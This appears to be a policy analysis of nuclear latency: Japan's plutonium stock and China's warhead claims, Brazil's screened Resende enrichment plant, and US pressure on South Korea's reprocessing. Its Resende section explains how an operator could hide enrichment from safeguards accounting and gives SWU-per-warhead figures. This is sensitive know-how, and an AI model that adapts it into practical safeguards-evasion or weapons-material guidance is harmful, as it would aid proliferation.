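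Some Japanese officials and politicians have described the civilian nuclear programme as a potential means of making weapons. In 1969 a planning group in the Foreign Ministry wrote that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, but should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them, and should see that other countries did not interfere. The ministry released the paper in 2010. In 2011, when many Japanese wanted to close the reactors for good, the former defence minister Ishiba Shigeru told the magazine *Sapio* that Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its reactors because they would let it build a warhead quickly. Ishiba, who became Prime Minister in 2024, called this a tacit deterrent. The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, the country's largest newspaper, made a similar argument about plutonium in a 2011 editorial. In 2012 the Japanese parliament added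 "national security" to the aims listed in the Atomic Energy Basic Act, though the government said that this referred to safeguards and protection against terrorism.

This is good evidence that some influential people valued nuclear latency, but weaker evidence about why Japan accumulated plutonium. The 1969 paper predates Japan's signing of the NPT, and it refers to general potential without proposing a stockpile. Another secret study, for the Cabinet's research office in 1968 and 1970, found that Japan could make nuclear weapons but would be less secure with them. Ishiba was defending an industry in trouble and may have used whatever argument would work. Latency also doesn't depend on the plutonium stock, because Japan would still have its enrichment plant at Rokkasho without it. The World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* lists the plant as having 150,000 SWU a year in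 operation, three times the capacity of Brazil's Resende.

The power companies and the waste problem most likely produced the stock, and some politicians probably saw the weapons option it gave Japan as a reason not to change course. Hedging, in the strict sense of deliberately keeping the ability to build weapons as insurance, would therefore be a supporting motive for some individuals. Nobody has published a document showing that a Japanese government ordered plutonium separated as a hedge.

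Public discussion of nuclear weapons has become more open since then. Al Jazeera's *هذه القوة النووية القادمة التي يجب أن يخشاها العالم* reports that an unnamed senior official told Japanese media in December 2025 that the country needed nuclear weapons, but admitted that getting them would be very hard. The government denied any change of policy. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae said in August 2026 that Japan "maintains" its three principles of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons, but would not say whether they would reappear in the security strategy due by the end of the year. nuclear-news' *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026) explains that the immediate issue is whether American nuclear-capable forces may enter Japan, which has little to do with plutonium. But Japan's taboo against nuclear weapons offers observers less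 reassurance than it did ten years ago.

### The American objections

American critics of the stock have mostly objected to the precedent it sets, the risk of terrorism and the poor economics of reprocessing, rather than claiming that Tokyo wants a bomb. In 2005 a group of scientists and former officials, including the former defence secretary William Perry, urged Japan to postpone Rokkasho indefinitely. They feared that an industrial reprocessing plant in a state without nuclear weapons would give others, including Iran, an excuse to build their own. President Barack Obama warned in Seoul in 2012 that the world could not go on accumulating separated plutonium while trying to keep it away from terrorists. In March 2016 Thomas Countryman, then the State Department's senior non-proliferation official, told a Senate committee that he would be glad to see every country stop reprocessing, which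 he thought made little economic sense. South Korea has since demanded the same rights as Japan, which partly bears out the worry about precedent.

These objections would apply to any holder of the material, however trustworthy, so Japan's good record does not resolve them. They have had some limited effect, in the 2016 shipment and the 2018 ceiling. But no president since 1988 has used the strongest tools available, which are suspending the advance consent and giving the six months' notice that would end the agreement.

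## Why does China read the same Japanese plutonium as a threat?

Chinese officials take their figures for Japan's plutonium from the same Cabinet Office reports that American officials read, so both governments are judging the same amount and grade of plutonium in the same places. When one observer compares two countries' stocks, these details always differ somewhat. American critics of Japan's stock worry mostly about theft and precedent, whereas the Chinese government says Japan wants nuclear weapons.

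### China's case

The fullest version of the Chinese argument is *Nuclear Ambitions of Japan's Right-Wing Forces* (2026), a 30-page report released on 8 January in Chinese and English. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association wrote it with the China Institute of Nuclear Industry Strategy, which is affiliated with the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, according to EurAsian Times (2026). China's Foreign Ministry repeated the report's central charge the same day, as Xinhua's *Beijing* (2026) reported.

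To assess Japan's capacity, the two bodies start from Japan's own total of 44.4 t of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. They add that Japan's F-35A fighters could carry the American B61-12 nuclear bomb, that its defence ministry is buying 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that its space rockets could become ballistic missiles. The plutonium figures are correct. The forecast is less reliable because it assumes the Rokkasho reprocessing plant will separate 8 t of plutonium a year, its full design output, while the operator plans 3.2 t in fiscal 2030. The delivery claims describe what the hardware could do in principle. Japan has no B61 bombs, and the Tomahawks it has ordered carry conventional warheads.

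Some Chinese writers also argue that such an uneconomic programme must have another purpose. *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* (2015), by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the China Institute of Nuclear Information and Economics, cited an estimate that running Rokkasho for 40 years would cost 8 trillion yen more than storing the spent fuel. An article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu attributes Japan's return to nuclear power to military intent as well as energy policy. But Japan's shortage of storage for spent fuel can explain an uneconomic plant at least as well as a weapons plan can.

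The historical claims go back to the Second World War, when Japan's army and navy each ran a bomb project. Both failed because of Allied bombing and a lack of good uranium. The January report then lists Japanese statements about the country's nuclear capability. In 1994, for example, Prime Minister Hata Tsutomu agreed that Japan could make nuclear weapons but had not done so because it had signed the NPT. Several of these quotations also mention a decision not to build weapons, so they are better evidence that Japan could build them than that it wants to.

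The report also bases a legal claim on the Potsdam Proclamation of 1945, which barred Japan from industries that would let it rearm. The two bodies infer that Japan may not keep nuclear materials and capabilities for weapons. Applied strictly, this could rule out any enrichment or reprocessing plant, since each could serve a weapons programme. But the NPT gives Japan the same rights as other members without nuclear weapons, and in 2015 the association itself accepted that Japan was entitled to peaceful nuclear energy.

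### The 5,500 warheads

On 30 March 2026, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, published a full-page article on Japan's defence industry that is the source of the best-known warhead estimate. It accused Japan of having "crossed a red line" and claimed that the country's 44.4 t of plutonium was enough for about 5,500 warheads, according to EurAsian Times. According to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 19* (2026), the article also accused Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Kawasaki Heavy Industries of taking part in wartime atrocities and then becoming arms makers under "civilian cover", and claimed that Tokyo was now spending 17.5 billion yen a year on adapting civilian technology for military use.

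The warhead figure is the whole stock divided by 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity. The association's 2015 study also used 8 kg but counted only the plutonium inside Japan. The table shows the results of both methods for each year.

| End of year | Total stock | Total divided by 8 kg | Held in Japan | Held in Japan divided by 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 47.8 t | 5,975 | 10.8 t | 1,350 |
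| 2024 | 44.4 t | 5,550 | 8.6 t | 1,080 |
| 2025 | 44.4 t | 5,550 | 9.9 t | 1,240 |

The Chinese headline number quadrupled, from 1,350 to about 5,500, while the stock shrank by either measure. About four fifths of the plutonium behind the 2026 figure was in Britain and France, out of Tokyo's reach. Chinese sources aren't alone in counting the total. PRI (2019), an American public radio organisation, wrote that Japan had enough for at least 6,000 warheads, roughly the result of the same division for the larger stock at that time.

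Even for the plutonium in Japan, the division leaves out most of the work of making a weapon, from separating the plutonium out of mixed oxide to building a tested warhead small enough for a missile. The figure of 5,500 is therefore a fair rough measure of the material, but it poorly reflects what Japan could build.

Some Chinese commentators also make claims about how quickly Japan could build warheads. In October 2026 the association's secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng, told the Russian news agency TASS that Japan could in theory make thousands within a few tens of days, according to the news site Vesti. At 8 kg each, 2,000 warheads would take 16 t of plutonium, more than Japan has at home. Even making 1,240 in sixty days would require production lines that could finish more than twenty a day, and nobody has shown that such lines exist. *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*,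 a 1news.az article relaying the TASS interview, reports that Dai bases his estimate on the few kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium that a simple warhead needs, but most of Japan's stock is lower-grade plutonium from power reactors.

Government spokespeople have been more careful. China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026) quotes a June statement by the defence ministry's Zhang Xiaogang that the stock would allow "a large number" of warheads "within a short period of time", a claim too vague to refute easily.

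### The charge of secret production

The January report also raises suspicions that Japan secretly made weapon-grade plutonium in Joyo, an experimental fast reactor that began operating in 1978. Until 1994, a uranium blanket surrounded the reactor's core. Such a blanket yields very pure plutonium-239, which is better for weapons than the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. American experts estimated that the blanket held about 40 kg of plutonium by March 1993. The 2015 study added 10 kg from the Monju reactor, bringing the total to about six significant quantities.

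The physics is sound, but the two bodies do not establish the secrecy. They cite Japan's reprocessing of spent fuel from Joyo in 1984, which they know about because Japan published it, and they do not show that any of that fuel came from the blanket. The estimate for 1993 is of plutonium that was still unseparated in the blanket.

The IAEA has applied comprehensive safeguards in Japan since 1977. Its inspectors check whether plutonium stays in peaceful use, whatever its grade, so Japan could have made very pure plutonium in a declared reactor without breaking any rule. The agency's broader conclusion for Japan is strong evidence against a hidden stock today, although the agency cannot recreate every measurement from the 1980s. The January report does not mention this conclusion, which is a serious omission because the report calls for the IAEA to do more about Japan.

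Japan relies heavily on this inspection record to defend its stockpile. The Cabinet Office puts the finding for 2025 near the front of its August 2026 report, and argues that the plutonium in Europe is unlikely to raise concern because factories there will turn it into reactor fuel before it is returned to Japan. Taniguchi Tomohiko, an adviser to the former prime minister Abe Shinzo, told PRI that the stockpile was as open to inspectors as a convenience store, and that Japan could build weapons only if its public let elected leaders do so in full view of the world. Inspections would probably reveal a decision to build weapons but cannot prevent one, and Beijing's case in 2026 is largely that the political restraint on Japan is weakening.

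### What changed in Tokyo

Events in Japan support this part of the Chinese case more than any other. Japan's governments have declared the three non-nuclear principles since 1967, and recent debate has mostly been about the third, which bars nuclear weapons from entering the country. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Abe suggested that Japan consider nuclear sharing, the NATO practice by which some allies host American nuclear weapons. Takaichi Sanae, then the ruling party's policy chief, wanted an exception to the third principle for emergencies. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio rejected the idea.

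Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. According to the January report, she gave an ambiguous answer in parliament on 11 November when asked whether the non-nuclear principles would stand. Three days later government sources said she was considering a review because she feared the third principle could keep nuclear-armed American ships out of Japanese ports. In December a senior official said Japan needed nuclear weapons, and the government's chief spokesman refused to clarify the matter. In March, *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu, 2026) said only that Takaichi might start a discussion. In July the defence minister, Koizumi Shinjiro, said Japan should discuss nuclear weapons policy "without any taboos", as China Daily reported in *Alarm raised over Japan's nuclear plans* (2026). Beijing replied on 20 August with a warning not to "play with fire", according to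 *Asia's nuclear arms race stops being hypothetical* (Aris, 2026).

A Chinese defence planner would be negligent to ignore this. Still, the January report claims more than it can support when it calls these events the result of "carefully orchestrated efforts" by the Japanese right. It also lists three former prime ministers and the serving justice minister among those who want to keep the principles or oppose nuclear weapons. One of them, Ishiba Shigeru, once praised Japan's reactors as a tacit deterrent but now says that possessing nuclear weapons would never benefit the country. A Chinese academic went further in China Daily and said that Japan had already breached the NPT. But talking about nuclear weapons does not breach the treaty, and admitting American ships would not change how Japan uses its plutonium.

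Relations between the two countries were also worsening over Taiwan. In November 2025 Takaichi said Japan could get involved militarily if China attacked the island. China halted diplomatic and public exchanges and later restricted 20 Japanese companies that use goods with both civilian and military applications, according to India.com, citing the *South China Morning Post*.

### Sincere, tactical or both?

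China probably has both real suspicions and political motives. Its suspicion of Japan is much older than the quarrel over Taiwan, but how loudly Beijing expresses it depends more on politics than on how much plutonium Japan holds.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Japan's Nuclear Future* (1996) described widespread suspicion in East Asia that the plutonium programme hid a weapons plan. China raised the matter at the IAEA's Board of Governors in March 2014, after media reports that Japan was storing 331 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, and China's Foreign Ministry answered questions about it 13 times between early 2014 and September 2015. During that period, South Korea's foreign minister also said that a country with far more nuclear material than it needs invites doubts about its intentions. South Korea is an American ally, so rivalry with Washington can't be the only reason to distrust Japan. Japan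 once ruled Korea and invaded China, and people in both countries remember it.

The association's 2015 study was sharp but practical in tone. It called the restart of Japan's reactors economically reasonable and accepted that Japan might need time to balance plutonium supply and use. It proposed giving Britain the Japanese plutonium stored there, handing part of the domestic stock to the IAEA, and delaying Rokkasho until Japan had a workable plan. It also repeated a projection that the stock could reach 100 t within about ten years if Rokkasho opened and MOX use fell behind. Rokkasho did not open, and the stock fell by more than 3 t.

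By January 2026 the association had shifted its emphasis away from the plutonium. Only two of the new report's ten recommendations directly address the plutonium stock, and none mentions Rokkasho, which was due for completion in little over a year. Most of the rest concern Takaichi's remarks, the three principles, the American alliance and what foreign bodies should say about Japan. China has also used the plutonium in other disputes. In February 2026 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, cited the 44.4 t while defending China's export controls on Japan, according to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media.

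The report recommends that Washington restrain Japan's nuclear ambitions and also stop protecting Japan with American nuclear weapons. The second recommendation could make a Japanese bomb more likely, because that protection is one of Japan's main reasons for not building one. The 2015 study had itself quoted the US secretary of state, John Kerry, saying in 2014 that Washington was working to keep Japan from feeling so threatened by North Korea that it armed itself.

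Russia's position has changed too. In 2007 a Russian company agreed to enrich uranium recovered in Europe from Japan's spent fuel, through the same reprocessing that produced the plutonium. By March 2014 Russia's ambassador in Vienna was asking the IAEA to concentrate its inspections on countries with such imbalances. After the Japanese debate of late 2025, Russian deputy foreign minister Andrey Rudenko warned of countermeasures against Japan's "militarization".

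China's own reporting makes its appeal to transparency harder to accept. In the 1990s it helped Japan and seven other states draw up guidelines under which each publishes its civil plutonium holdings every year. China later stopped publishing its figures, though its 2015 study urged Japan to keep releasing detailed data. Japan's 2026 report lists China's holdings as "Unreported". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, relays an allegation that China has increased its production of civil plutonium and is secretly trying to divert it to weapons. Beijing says much the same about Tokyo, but China already has a nuclear arsenal and, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, has no duty to put all its civil material under safeguards. China's failure to report does not reduce Japan's surplus, but it suggests that Beijing is not applying a general rule about civil plutonium.

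Even a scrupulous Chinese government would have reason to worry more than an American one. A Japanese bomb would be meant mainly to deter China and North Korea. Unlike China, the United States has troops in Japan, a treaty that Japan depends on, and a legal right to suspend its consent to Japanese reprocessing. If China misjudged Japan's intentions, it would have few ways to correct the mistake.

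## Why was Brazil's partly screened enrichment plant tolerated?

Brazil's case suggests that alliance is not the main reason Washington accepts Japan's plutonium. In 2004, when Brazil put screens between IAEA inspectors and its new centrifuges at Resende, American officials left Brazil and the agency to work it out, even though Brazil's alliance with the United States is weaker than Japan's. Both countries belong to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact for the Americas, but Brazil hosts no American bases and has no promise of nuclear protection like Japan's. In 1977 it ended a 25-year-old military agreement with Washington. Brazil's armed forces had also run a secret nuclear programme, and the country has never accepted the Additional Protocol.

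### The secret programme

The programme grew out of a disappointing purchase. In 1975 Brazil's military government agreed to buy a complete fuel cycle from West Germany, with two reactors at first, six more later, and plants for enrichment and reprocessing. India had tested a nuclear explosive the year before, and Washington tried to stop the sale but, according to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, only persuaded West Germany to attach safeguards to the technology. The German enrichment method, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, proved unworkable.

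In 1979 the government started a second programme in secret, outside international safeguards. The navy worked on centrifuges and a small submarine reactor, the army planned a graphite reactor, which is well suited to making weapon-grade plutonium, and the air force studied enrichment with lasers. The navy got furthest. Morrison reports in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that its scientists built their first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984. When the government announced in 1987 that Brazil could enrich uranium, the navy's laboratory had reportedly made a few kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2% uranium-235, not far above the natural 0.7%. In 1989 officials reported small amounts at 20%.

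Competition with Argentina, which had its own covert programme, drove much of this work. José Sarney, president from 1985 to 1990, said in 2005 that the military had tried to build a bomb and that he had stopped it. A former head of the nuclear energy commission replied that the work had continued until 1990. A parliamentary inquiry that year reportedly found designs for two devices, one of 12 kilotons and one of 20 to 30. Most analysts believe Brazil had the skill to make a weapon but never made one, and small amounts of uranium enriched to 20% would not have been enough for one.

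Civilians returned to power in 1985, and the 1988 constitution restricted all nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. The air force had secretly prepared a shaft about 300 metres deep for nuclear tests at the Cachimbo air base in the Amazon. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello went there and shovelled earth into the shaft in front of the press. The army and air force projects soon ended, but the navy kept its centrifuges. Morrison cites the political scientist Michael Barletta's view that the armed forces tacitly gave up the bomb in exchange for a continuing role in nuclear technology.

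Brazil lifted its reservation to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, only in 1994, and joined the NPT in 1998. In the 1980s it had therefore not promised to declare all its nuclear material, so hiding the programme did not break such a promise. Foreign governments could treat the episode as the conduct of a former regime that had made fewer commitments.

### Mutual inspection with Argentina

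Brazil and Argentina, which were rivals, began by visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1988 Brazil's president, José Sarney, arranged for Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, to tour the Brazilian navy's enrichment site at Aramar, near São Paulo. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that they did.

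ABACC has a small secretariat in Rio de Janeiro and borrows inspectors from the nuclear authorities of Brazil and Argentina. It sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, where they check accounts and nuclear material much as IAEA inspectors do. Each country can therefore see how much material the other has and where it is, but the system does not require either to reveal how its machines work.

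In December 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed a safeguards agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, known as the Quadripartite Agreement, which came into force in 1994. The IAEA also inspects the plants and has to reach its own conclusions, but it must avoid duplicating ABACC's work unnecessarily. It may ask for "only the minimum amount of information and data" it needs, and must protect technological secrets. Brazil relied on these clauses in 2004.

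This arrangement gave Washington a reassurance it lacks in East Asia. Argentina, the neighbour with most to fear from a Brazilian bomb, had its own nationals inside Brazil's plants, while China has no comparable role in Japan. But Argentina had its own interest in the Resende dispute. Squassoni and Fite report that its officials opposed new limits on enrichment, apparently because they did not want Brazil to have a capability that Argentina lacked.

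### The screens at Resende

In 2000 Brazil's state nuclear company hired the navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 km from Rio de Janeiro. IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in February and March 2004. Diplomats told the Washington Post that the inspectors had found walls and draped coverings hiding much of the equipment (Slevin, *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*). Panels concealed both the spinning rotors and the casings around them.

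Brazilian officials said they were protecting a commercial secret. Their centrifuges reportedly used electromagnetic bearings to levitate the rotor, and the officials claimed this made the machines 25% more efficient than others. They expected two hours' notice before an inspection and worried that this would be too short to cover the sensitive parts. They also pointed out that the IAEA had accepted screens at the navy's pilot plant for years.

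Some specialists doubted the secret was worth much, because Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had reportedly tried a similar bearing and dropped it as inefficient. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, by Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin, suggests that Brazil was more likely hiding where its design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge manufacturer, whom Germany wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq. Palmer and Milhollin cite evidence that he had helped Brazil too. The IAEA was also tracing the customers of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Either an embarrassing purchase or a real trade secret could explain the screens without any plan for a weapon.

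Brazil still offered inspectors the uranium going in and coming out, and tests of the surroundings. These measurements can verify a good deal. Uranium and its isotopes do not disappear in a centrifuge, so the amounts have to balance:

F = P + T, and F·f = P·p + T·t

The letters stand for feed, product and tails, as in the separative-work formula. Removing declared uranium leaves a gap in the balance, but inspectors cannot distinguish a small gap from measurement error. Swabs taken near the equipment can also pick up microscopic particles of highly enriched uranium.

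The balance cannot reveal uranium that never entered the books. An operator could connect some centrifuges to a hidden supply and draw off the product separately. The declared figures would still add up, but the plant would look less productive than it was. If the operator of a plant the size of today's Resende understated its capacity by a tenth, the hidden 5,000 SWU a year would be almost enough for one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium. Swabs would not necessarily detect the hidden product, because it might match the declared enrichment, and the operator could finish enriching it elsewhere. Palmer and Milhollin argued that screens had mattered less at the pilot plant because it was too small to hide much.

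The two sides settled in November, after months of deadlock. Three IAEA officials visited on 19 October, and inspectors returned from 16 to 18 November and were reportedly satisfied. On 24 November, Campos announced that enrichment would begin by the end of the year. The terms are confidential, and accounts differ. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first group of four cascades but had to redesign the casings for later ones. Morrison cites reports that Brazil shrank the panels, let inspectors see pipes and valves, and accepted closer monitoring where gas enters and leaves the cascades. If inspectors can see the pipes, the compromise answered much of the most serious objection, because a hidden gas supply needs its own pipe.

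### Five to six warheads a year

Palmer and Milhollin published their article in *Science* on 22 October, during these talks. They calculated that the plant could at first make enough uranium-235 for five to six warheads a year, if Brazil configured it for that purpose. They assumed a capacity of 20,000 SWU a year and 16 kg of uranium enriched to 93.5% for each warhead. The separative-work formula gives about 3,200 SWU per warhead with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the tails, or 3,800 with 0.2%. The plant's capacity would then be enough for 6.2 or 5.3 warheads a year, which agrees with their estimate. The IAEA's significant quantity is larger, at 25 kg of uranium-235, and the plant would make fewer than four of these a year.

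Their forecast of how fast the plant would grow was much less accurate. The table compares it with the capacity of the cascades Brazil had brought into operation, using the World Nuclear Association's figure of 5,000 to 6,000 SWU per cascade.

| Forecast for | Capacity assumed (SWU a year) | Warheads a year | What Brazil had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 20,000 | 5 to 6 | One cascade in 2005, about 5,000 to 6,000 SWU |
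| 2010 | 100,000 | 26 to 31 | Three cascades in 2012, about 15,000 to 18,000 SWU |
| 2014 | 200,000 | 53 to 63 | Ten cascades in late 2022, about 50,000 SWU |

In 2009, its first year of production, Resende made 730 kg of uranium enriched to 4%. That took roughly 3,900 SWU, about as much enrichment work as one warhead would need by Palmer and Milhollin's figures.

The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission reacted angrily to the article. Campos and other officials replied that the constitution bound Brazil to peaceful use, that the agreement with Argentina was a further check, and that nobody had found Brazil in breach of the NPT. Those are good reasons to think Brazil would not use the plant for weapons, but they do not rebut the calculation of what the plant could do. Palmer and Milhollin themselves wrote that there was little evidence Brazil intended to become a nuclear power.

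### Why Washington let it pass

Washington did not try to stop the plant, though American envoys pressed Brazil to cooperate with IAEA inspectors. *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal and Williams, 2004) reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell, visiting Brazil on 5 October 2004, called the dispute "a matter between Brazil and the IAEA". A senior State Department official had told Slevin that Brazil would get its enrichment capability under safeguards. Another American official saw no reason to suspect problems.

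Squassoni and Fite write that US official statements justified tolerating the plant by citing Brazil's democracy and non-proliferation record. That record was short, as Brazil had been in the NPT for only six years. While campaigning for president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had compared the treaty to being told to disarm and keep a slingshot while the other side comes with a cannon. His first science minister said Brazil would not renounce its knowledge of nuclear fission. The government disowned the remark, and the minister later resigned.

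Alliance does not easily explain why Washington's attitude has changed since the 1970s. It fought the West German sale when Brazil had an anti-communist military government, then accepted Resende under a left-wing president who criticised the NPT. In between, Brazil had closed the test site, opened its plants to Argentina and the IAEA, and joined the treaty. It probably also helped that Brazil had no enemy against which it obviously needed a bomb, and that Washington would have had to offer a lot to stop the plant. Squassoni and Fite thought that persuading Brazil to abandon it might require help with naval reactors, money for the unfinished Angra 3 power station, and support for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

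James Goodby, a former US nuclear negotiator, objected to this approach. "You have to apply the same rules to adversaries as you do to friends," he told Slevin. He opposed such a plant in Brazil because he did not want them in Iran or North Korea. Wolfsthal and Williams complained that the administration saw proliferation only as a problem of bad actors and was ignoring President George W. Bush's own proposal that February to stop enrichment spreading to new countries.

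The critics expected Iran to benefit in two ways. Iran was building a centrifuge plant at Natanz under the same treaty, so if Brazil could screen its machines for commercial reasons, Iran could ask to do the same. Each new enrichment plant that the United States accepted in a state without nuclear weapons would also make it harder to argue that Iran should have none. Lawrence Scheinman of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, told Slevin that Brazil's example could encourage countries like Iran to go ahead.

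American officials had a reasonable answer to the second point. Iran had hidden its enrichment programme for 18 years, while Brazil had been open about its plans since the early 1990s. A rule that took account of past concealment could treat the two differently without favouring friends. Such a rule would not justify giving inspectors in Brazil a worse view of the centrifuges, and Goodby was right about that. Iran's main disputes with the IAEA turned out to be about undeclared work rather than screens.

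### Submarine fuel and the Additional Protocol

Resende's ten cascades meet only part of Brazil's reactor needs, and the state nuclear company plans 30 more. The plant's licence from the regulator CNEN (2022) limits the quantity and enrichment of the uranium there, and the operator may move enriched uranium out only after sampling and verification. The navy, which still supplies the centrifuges, has a separate plant at Aramar for a nuclear-powered submarine.

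The submarine project dates from 1979. It has cost about 40 billion reais since 2008, a figure that includes four conventional submarines, according to BBC News Brasil's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). The launch date has slipped from 2024 to 2033 and then to 2037. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that engineers are assembling a prototype of the reactor and propulsion system on land, and that the navy will first test it with steam from an ordinary boiler. The navy hopes to run the reactor within five years and plans to arm the submarine only with conventional torpedoes.

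The NPT allows submarine reactors, but their fuel is hard to inspect because a submarine can stay at sea for months. Fuel enriched to just under 20%, the navy's limit, also needs little more enrichment work to reach weapon grade. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets Brazil use safeguarded material for propulsion under special procedures, which it must first agree with the IAEA.

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin negotiating an arrangement for its naval reactor fuel, and submitted a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) says the agency responded that autumn with its own outline, designed to protect secret information while showing that nobody had diverted the fuel. By September 2024 Brazil had supplied updated design information for the land-based reactor, and inspectors had tested a way of checking the building without seeing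 sensitive parts. Any agreement will go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. As of November 2026 no country had concluded one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia and South Korea are also negotiating, so any agreement Brazil reaches may become a model for American allies.

Some IAEA officials have suggested that Brazil accept the Additional Protocol. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, told BBC News Brasil that he opposes it because Brazil cannot accept anything that compromises its defence. In 2004 a Brazilian diplomat called the protocol's extra inspections unnecessary for an open democracy with a strong record, and Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments until the nuclear-weapon states made more progress on disarmament. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members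 coordinate controls on nuclear exports, eased the pressure in 2011 by accepting a regional system like ABACC as an interim alternative to the protocol for countries that want to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology.

ABACC is a poor substitute in one respect, because its routine inspections concentrate on declared material and plants. Brazil once hid an entire programme, so this gap matters more there than in a country with no such past.

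### New talk of weapons

Brazilian officials have recently given outsiders more reason to worry. On 5 September 2025 the energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said Brazil might one day need nuclear weapons for its defence, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. He presented this as a long-term question, and days later his ministry said that he was a pacifist and that Brazil could use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, Zona Militar reported. But in March 2026 he told a congressional committee that Brazil should use nuclear technology for defence, and suggested changing the constitution. Folha de Pernambuco's *Silveira volta a defender uso nuclear no setor de defesa* also reports that, in a note, the ministry affirmed Brazil's international commitments but defended the people's right to debate how to preserve the country's "absolute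 sovereignty".

President Lula has argued only for the nuclear submarine, saying in August that Brazil could not keep its head down all its life (O Tempo, *Ao defender submarino nuclear, Lula diz que Brasil não pode ficar*, 2026). Renan Santos, a 2026 presidential candidate who held no office, called for a nuclear bomb as a deterrent (Silva and Kawaguti, *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear*, 2026).

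None of this is a weapons policy. Changing the constitution would take two three-fifths votes in each house of Congress, and Brazil would still be bound by the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco. But Silveira was a serving minister speaking under his own name, while the Japanese official who alarmed Beijing with a similar remark in December 2025 was anonymous.

The reaction at the IAEA was much milder. The Board of Governors discussed Brazil's submarine in November 2025, less than three months after Silveira's first remark, and neither Japan's statement nor Australia's mentioned him. Japan's, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025), welcomed faster talks and encouraged all states to accept the Additional Protocol. Australia's, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, praised Brazil's cooperation. Australia had a reason to be polite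 because it needs a similar arrangement for its own submarines. Brazil also has no neighbour that sees it as China sees Japan. *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (Gallas, 2026) names the lack of an external threat, along with cost, as a reason Brazil never built a bomb.

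## Why is South Korea, an ally, still denied what Japan has?

South Korea is a much closer ally of the United States than Brazil is. Washington keeps about 28,500 troops there and promises to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea also has a better commercial case for making nuclear fuel than Brazil or Iran, because it runs 26 reactors and buys all their enriched uranium abroad. Yet American governments have refused it enrichment and reprocessing for half a century. The refusal began with a South Korean bomb programme, which Washington could stop because South Korea depended heavily on the United States.

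### How Washington stopped the bomb programme

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, had reasons to doubt American protection. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions, and by 1974 South Vietnam, which also relied on American support, was losing its war. Late that year Park authorised work on weapons technology to give South Korea a long-term nuclear option, according to a 1978 CIA report that the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* examines. History News Network's *Secret South Korean Nuclear Weapons Program Created Anxiety in Washington in Mid-1970s* describes a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, which claimed that Park had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977. Whether Park wanted the option or had decided to build mattered little to Washington, because the small reprocessing plant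 South Korea was trying to buy from France would have served either aim.

South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, but this did not reassure American officials. A declassified State Department cable published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research centre, warned that a reprocessing plant would increase South Korea's weapons potential whatever its main purpose. Another document in the collection said that South Korea had "no economic need" for the plant. That was hard to dispute, since the country's first power reactor did not start up until 1977.

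American officials also judged South Korea's plant partly by the alarm it would cause abroad, including among adversaries. In 1975 Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff predicted in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that most people would assume South Korea was working seriously on a bomb. They expected North Korea to press its allies for a similar plant, and thought China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory.

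The United States could use both nuclear supply and its security guarantee as leverage over South Korea. Seoul wanted $249 million in American credits for its second power reactor, and the chairman of the responsible House subcommittee told the Export-Import Bank that it should probably not lend the money unless Seoul gave up the French reprocessing plant. A document in the National Security Archive shows that American officials also planned to confirm that they would not authorise any national reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Korean officials whether the plant was worth endangering the whole partnership, including military protection.

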